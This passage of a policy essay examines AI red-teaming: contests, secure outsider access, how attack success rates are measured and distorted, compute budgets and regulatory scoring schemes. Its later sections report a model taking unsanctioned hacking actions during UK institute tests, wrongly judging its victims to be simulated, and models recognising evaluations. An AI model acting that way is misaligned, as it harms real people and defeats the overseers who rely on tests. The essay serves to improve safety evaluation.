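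The organisers scored the participants in a "capture-the-flag" contest and chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, at a security conference that October. These testers worked in two teams and attacked office software from four companies, looking for six kinds of harm. They also judged whether NIST's generative AI profile was a useful guide for such work. The third exercise, with Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

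Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. They report that the Singapore exercise supplied data for new benchmarks and showed the government where to do more work. But the paper gives no success rates, doesn't explain how the organisers scored an attack, and doesn't compare the public's results with a professional team's. The paper shows that hundreds of people will take part, but not that they find harms professionals miss, which was the main reason for inviting them.

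Private contests can also attract many participants. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public arena with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

### Letting outsiders further in

Developers hesitate to give outsiders deeper access than customers get, because a leak could do a lot of damage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the dangers of each kind of access, for closed models only. The report was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. The researchers held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all.

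The report lists seven risks:

- theft of the model, by copying its weights or training an imitation on its answers
- reconstruction of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or access keys
- access that continues after the test has ended.

Any of these could lead to someone using the model to do harm, and some have happened before. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights later appeared on a public file-sharing network.

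Hurel and colleagues rate each risk as high, medium or low for each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind, because a tester, or someone who stole the tester's password, could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Asking questions and reading answers is among the safest, but it still carries a high risk of jailbreaks and some risk that a competitor will copy the model. The researchers based the ratings on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and describe them as indicative.

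For each risk, the report suggests technical, procedural and contractual protections. A developer might let testers work on the weights only in a secure environment that nothing can leave, give them hardware keys, and make every login expire automatically. Testers might accept security checks and delete their data afterwards. Contracts could require them to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours and protect good-faith research from legal claims. In the longer term, Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on names for levels of access, write shared security standards and exchange information about incidents.

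Some of these protections could make a test less independent. The report recommends logging testers' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which would help to catch someone copying the model. But the logs would also show the developer what the testers were trying, and the EU's Code bars signatories from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs without permission. An independent body could hold the logs, check them for signs of theft, and show them to the developer only if something looked suspicious.

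The framework also assumes a contract or memorandum between the developer and the tester. It could help a university laboratory persuade a developer to give it access, but it does little for a researcher who has found a jailbreak through an ordinary account and needs a safe harbour and a reply from the developer.

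## How to judge whether a model was tested enough

No law in the EU, the UK or the US sets how many jailbreak attempts are enough or what attack success rate is too high, so someone has to decide for each model whether the testing justifies a release. It helps to estimate how often the model would fail with the people who will actually use and attack it, and to ask how precise that estimate is. Testing can fall short because there were too few attempts or because the attempts were unlike real ones. Making more attempts of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

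### Success per attempt and success per request

Testers can calculate an attack success rate in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The rate per request is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests 50 times each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per request could be as low as 2%, if every attempt succeeded for two requests and none did for the rest, or as high as 100%, if one attempt succeeded for each request.

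If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attack attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A company could truthfully report either 2% or 64% for the same model, but 64% is the better guide to what a patient attacker can do.

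Real attempts aren't independent, though. One reason is that some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. In each row of this table the average chance per attempt is 2%:

| How the weakness is spread over 100 requests | Requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Half have a 4% chance, the rest none | 44% |
| Ten have a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% |
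| Two always succeed, the rest never | 2% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft found the same effect in practice in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They put 100 harmful requests to older Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings. At most settings, about 20% of single replies were harmful. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply rose as the settings made the replies more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of a harmful reply to a small chance.

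The formula can understate the danger because an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt has a growing chance of success. Account bans can make it overstate the danger because they limit the number of attempts. If a company suspends an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with a 2% chance each time succeeds about 10% of the time before losing the account, though they may open another.

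Tests of dangerous capabilities use the same kind of count. The UK institute's main statistic from its pre-deployment tests is "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* tries, according to the post *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. This measure is suitable because a criminal needs only one success. But the post warns that a pass rate doesn't show how the model reached its answer and software bugs can distort the result.

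Repetition matters even more for agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) reports tests in which coding agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models. About 54% of the variation in results came from running the same set-up again. A single run per task would therefore be a poor basis for calling one agent more capable than another.

### What a clean result proves

If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

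This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. With 30 clean attempts, the true rate could still be about 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes around 3,000 clean attempts. Even a 1% rate is not obviously safe, because an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the attacks that matter. Repeating 30 requests ten times each gives testers less evidence than making 300 different requests. If they use 300 variations on one jailbreak, they learn a lot about that jailbreak but little about others.

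### Why rates from different reports rarely compare

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same thing and each is a sound measurement of it. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example, in which nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

One red-teaming paper compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers judged the first method on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may come more from the number of tries than from the methods.

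The Microsoft team then tried 160 harmful requests on another Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, sampling 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeated attempts alone accounted for much of the success credited to sophisticated attacks.

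The choice of requests can also distort a rate. Those 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some were harmless questions, such as how adult websites' subscriptions work, and a model that answers them gets a worse score for being helpful. Of the ten requests about political activities, the team judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would clearly be fine.

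Jailbreaks that testers develop against the model itself are a harder test than ones they reuse from another model. A new model can look robust simply because nobody has had time to develop jailbreaks for it.

Someone, or more often another AI model, also has to judge whether each reply was harmful. If the judge catches a certain share of the real successes and wrongly counts a certain share of the failures, then

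measured rate = share caught × true rate + share wrongly counted × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally safe models get different scores because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Attacks succeed 50% of the time on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

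One study found that its judges often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Such mistakes distort the results more as models improve. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is nearly 6%, and most of the counted successes are errors.

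The reported rate of harmful replies also depends on the cut-off score. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to score each reply from 1 to 10, with a score of 6 or more counted as harmful. A cut-off of 8 could have lowered the rate for the same replies but not raised it.

A team that repeats its own test may get a different attack success rate. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate describes a single testing session and may not be reproducible in an audit. They suggest averaging it over repeated runs.

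Readers can rarely correct for these differences afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Correcting a comparison usually requires a record of every attempt, so requiring developers to keep such records would do more to make results comparable than requiring them to publish a percentage. This criticism of rates does not apply to using red-teaming to find flaws, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

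### Which harms, and how skilled the testers were

A good result applies only to the harms that the testers tried. One set of test questions that Srivastava and colleagues review divides harm into more than 100 kinds of risk. If testers spread 300 attempts evenly over 100 kinds, each kind gets three. Three attempts without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%, so testers would learn almost nothing about any one kind of risk from an overall score of zero failures.

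Srivastava and colleagues note that most testing is in English, and they cite a Chinese-language benchmark that exposed weaknesses English tests had missed. A developer that sells a model worldwide but tests it in only one language has left much of its product untested. The tests should also fit the product. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, whose score means little unless the attacks concern banking.

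Testers' skill is harder to measure. The UK institute's experts found one universal jailbreak in ten minutes, but the other took them more than seven hours. A team that stopped after an hour would have found only the first. If a report gives the testers' hours and experience, readers can tell what kind of attacker the model was tested against.

The time for testing seems to be shrinking. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said in July that they were getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs were rising. The Code of Practice has a few requirements meant to prevent this, such as 20 business days for most tests, but they bind only its signatories.

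Testers can save some of that time with *optstop*, a free tool from the UK institute introduced in AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). It keeps a test running where the result is still uncertain and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool accounts for chance variation, but it can't show whether a more skilled tester would have found a different attack.

### How much computing power the model gets

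An agent working on a hard task can plan, try something, notice a mistake and start again. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers normally cap how many the agent can use. If the cap is too low, the agent fails because it runs out of tokens, and the testers may conclude that it can't do the task.

*More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, shows how much a model's test results can depend on the number of tokens it is allowed. Models needed at least 10 million tokens per task to solve around 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and some tasks took 50 million. One simulated network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On public software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 25%.

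The institute also measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it drops below 80%. On hacking tasks, increasing the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this length from about 2 hours to about 14. If a developer's safety framework required extra safeguards once a model could do a skilled hacker's day of work, the same model would be well under the threshold with the smaller budget and over it with the larger one.

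Tests with small computing budgets also understate how fast models are improving. Newer models make better use of extra computing power, and the institute found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A regulator that relied only on the smaller-budget test would overestimate how much time it has.

More computing power doesn't improve results on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. So far, hacking and software are the only areas where it has linked a task's length to the number of tokens needed. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a research organisation that studies AI risk, also finds diminishing returns and a plateau in every period it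 examined.

So performance usually has a ceiling, and the test should have come close to it. Reaching that point may be getting harder. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving at budgets far beyond any they had for a single task during training. If so, even the developer may not know what a model can do with a very large budget until someone tests it with one.

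The institute responds by reporting a curve of scores at several budgets. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is a minimum. The institute is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test. A rule could require this curve now, since publishing what testers have already measured would take little work and give attackers no usable details. Testers could limit the largest runs to the abilities a developer is relying on to call a model safe.

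### Testing what people will use, and testing it again

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team tries to attack complete products, including the ordinary software around the model. A company that tests only the bare model can miss a weakness in how its product handles a user's files. In Akata's experiments, the information users gave an agent affected its results more than the time limit or the size of the model. Giving an agent a checking tool greatly changed whether it checked its answer, while telling it to check had little effect. If a developer tests an agent with one set of tools and sells it with another, the tests covered a different system from the one on sale.

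The July incident at the UK institute illustrates how much the conditions matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%. The institute had switched off the hacking filters, so the figure is a warning about what the underlying model may do. It doesn't estimate how often customers of Fable 5, which has those filters, would see such behaviour.

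Making a test more realistic can also make it riskier. The institute had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes are sensible, but an agent may have fewer ways to succeed in a more closed environment. Evaluators should state which tools they removed, so that readers don't mistake the effect of those restrictions for a weakness in the model.

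Test results also go out of date. Srivastava and colleagues say red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the product. A newer model isn't necessarily better at everything the developer tested before. The UK institute found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. OpenAI found in November that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in both of its latest models.

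Outside testers may not get the chance to check an updated model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first release for which Anthropic bypassed the institute. The institute's earlier work on Mythos 5 was still informative, but the institute could not tell whether an update had fixed the behaviour it found or made it worse.

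Repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a fixed set of earlier attacks after each change, and to bring the experts back when the results change, when the model gains new tools, or when the developer changes a safeguard that the release decision relied on.

### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and that assumption has become weaker. In December 2026 the UK's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people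 catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. By the earlier arithmetic, the true failure rate without that suspicion could be as high as about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 scenarios counted. Those 40 scenarios may also be unusual, so the true rate could be even higher.

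A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. Anthropic tried to measure more directly whether the suspicion affects behavior. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal signals, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is consistent with the 96% because considering the possibility of a test is much more common than acting on it.

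cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair. Without that information, a reader who knows that 43% of the transcripts are affected can't tell whether to discount the good results slightly or throw most of them out. Developers could run matched pairs of scenarios, one more obviously artificial than the other, and publish the difference in behaviour.

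Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. The UK institute's researchers reran simulated versions of the July incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which counts against the defence that it was only playing along with a game. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

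That seems right, and it means good and bad results deserve different weight. A model that attacks people whenever it decides they aren't real is dangerous, because it may decide wrongly. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the evaluation.

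Test awareness probably matters least for jailbreaks. A disguised request for help with a weapon looks suspicious whoever sends it, so a model that refuses because the request looks like a test will probably also refuse a criminal who uses the same words. Test awareness matters most for long tasks in which an agent could do something harmful that nobody asked for.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

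Security theatre means visible precautions that reassure people without making them safer. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to red-teaming. They objected to presenting red-teaming as a solution to every possible risk when its public definitions were so vague, but they accepted that companies may use it effectively in private. They also published a bank of questions for people planning or reporting an exercise.

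The best testing has improved a lot since then. The UK institute now reports how scores change with the computing budget, SecureBio publishes its testing dates and the versions it used, and OpenAI gives a margin of error for its main cybersecurity jailbreak result. The EU's Code calls for adequate elicitation and for results that others can reproduce. In 2024, readers could seldom learn any of this about a leading model.

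The charge still applies elsewhere. Majumdar and colleagues complained in 2025 that AI red-teaming concentrated on technical flaws in models and had lost touch with decades of practice in cybersecurity. They consider red-teaming only a small part of the tools AI safety needs. A company can still announce that it has red-teamed a model without saying which attackers it tested against or for how long. In California, it can meet its legal duty by describing tests that it designed and graded itself.

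There is also no agreed standard to hold companies to. In October 2026 the UK's AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. It plans to develop better practices with the industry, which could later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

One way to judge whether a test was meaningful is to ask what result would have delayed the release. If the developer named that result beforehand, the test could have affected the decision to release, even if its methods were imperfect. But even a thousand hours of expert attacks were mainly for show if the developer would have launched the model whatever the results.

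### Grading the rules themselves

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for scoring a country's whole set of official AI policies. It covers seven countries and the EU, and has 25 criteria in five categories. One criterion, "Red Teaming and Auditing", has four parts: compulsory independent audits, prevention of misuse, requirements for red-teaming, and other outside scrutiny. The evaluator scores each part from 1 to 5 and must cite the provision that justifies the score.

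For red-teaming requirements, the scores are:

1. The policy doesn't mention red-teaming.
2. It encourages red-teaming but doesn't define it.
3. It gives some guidelines.
4. It clearly defines the requirements.
5. It has comprehensive requirements, including specific methods and scenarios.

The scale separates vague rules from detailed ones, which addresses part of the 2024 complaint, but a detailed rule can still require too little testing. A rule that made every developer try the same 20 prompts once each, by a named method and in named scenarios, could score a 5. A model that passed all 20 could still have a failure rate of about 14%, and developers would soon train their models to pass.

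| Condition for a good test | In the scale for red-teaming | Closest match elsewhere in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of harms | Specific scenarios, at the top score | A criterion on the range of risks |
| Testers' skill and time | Nothing | Expertise of the oversight body, but not of testers |
| Computing budget and elicitation | Nothing | General guidelines on testing |
| The system as people use it | Nothing | Guidelines on deployment and monitoring |
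| Repeat tests after changes | Nothing | Continuous evaluation, at the top score for monitoring |
| Test awareness | Nothing | Nothing |

Prabhakar and colleagues write that evaluators should consider whether testers have enough independence and access, and whether a bad result leads to repairs. The scale for red-teaming includes none of these criteria. Requiring them for a score of 4 or 5 would improve the scale more than asking for further detail.

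Under the default weights, red-teaming requirements also make up only 1% of a country's total. A government that went from ignoring red-teaming to the best possible rules would gain 0.04 points on the five-point scale. This is a good reason to follow the authors' advice to look at the separate scores instead of the total. The default also leaves out state laws, so the annual audits in Illinois wouldn't improve the American score. The framework grades policies as written, and its authors don't claim that it measures enforcement or results.

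A second scheme assesses what a country's institutions have done. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from November, has criteria for whether they have published red-team results for specific models, whether they have tested whole systems or agents, and whether official guidance on methods exists. Unlike the August scale, this scheme distinguishes between a model and a product, and a government can't meet the first two criteria just by writing a policy. But the criteria require only that results exist, so an institute that published one careless test of one model would meet the first criterion as fully as one that spent three weeks testing each release.
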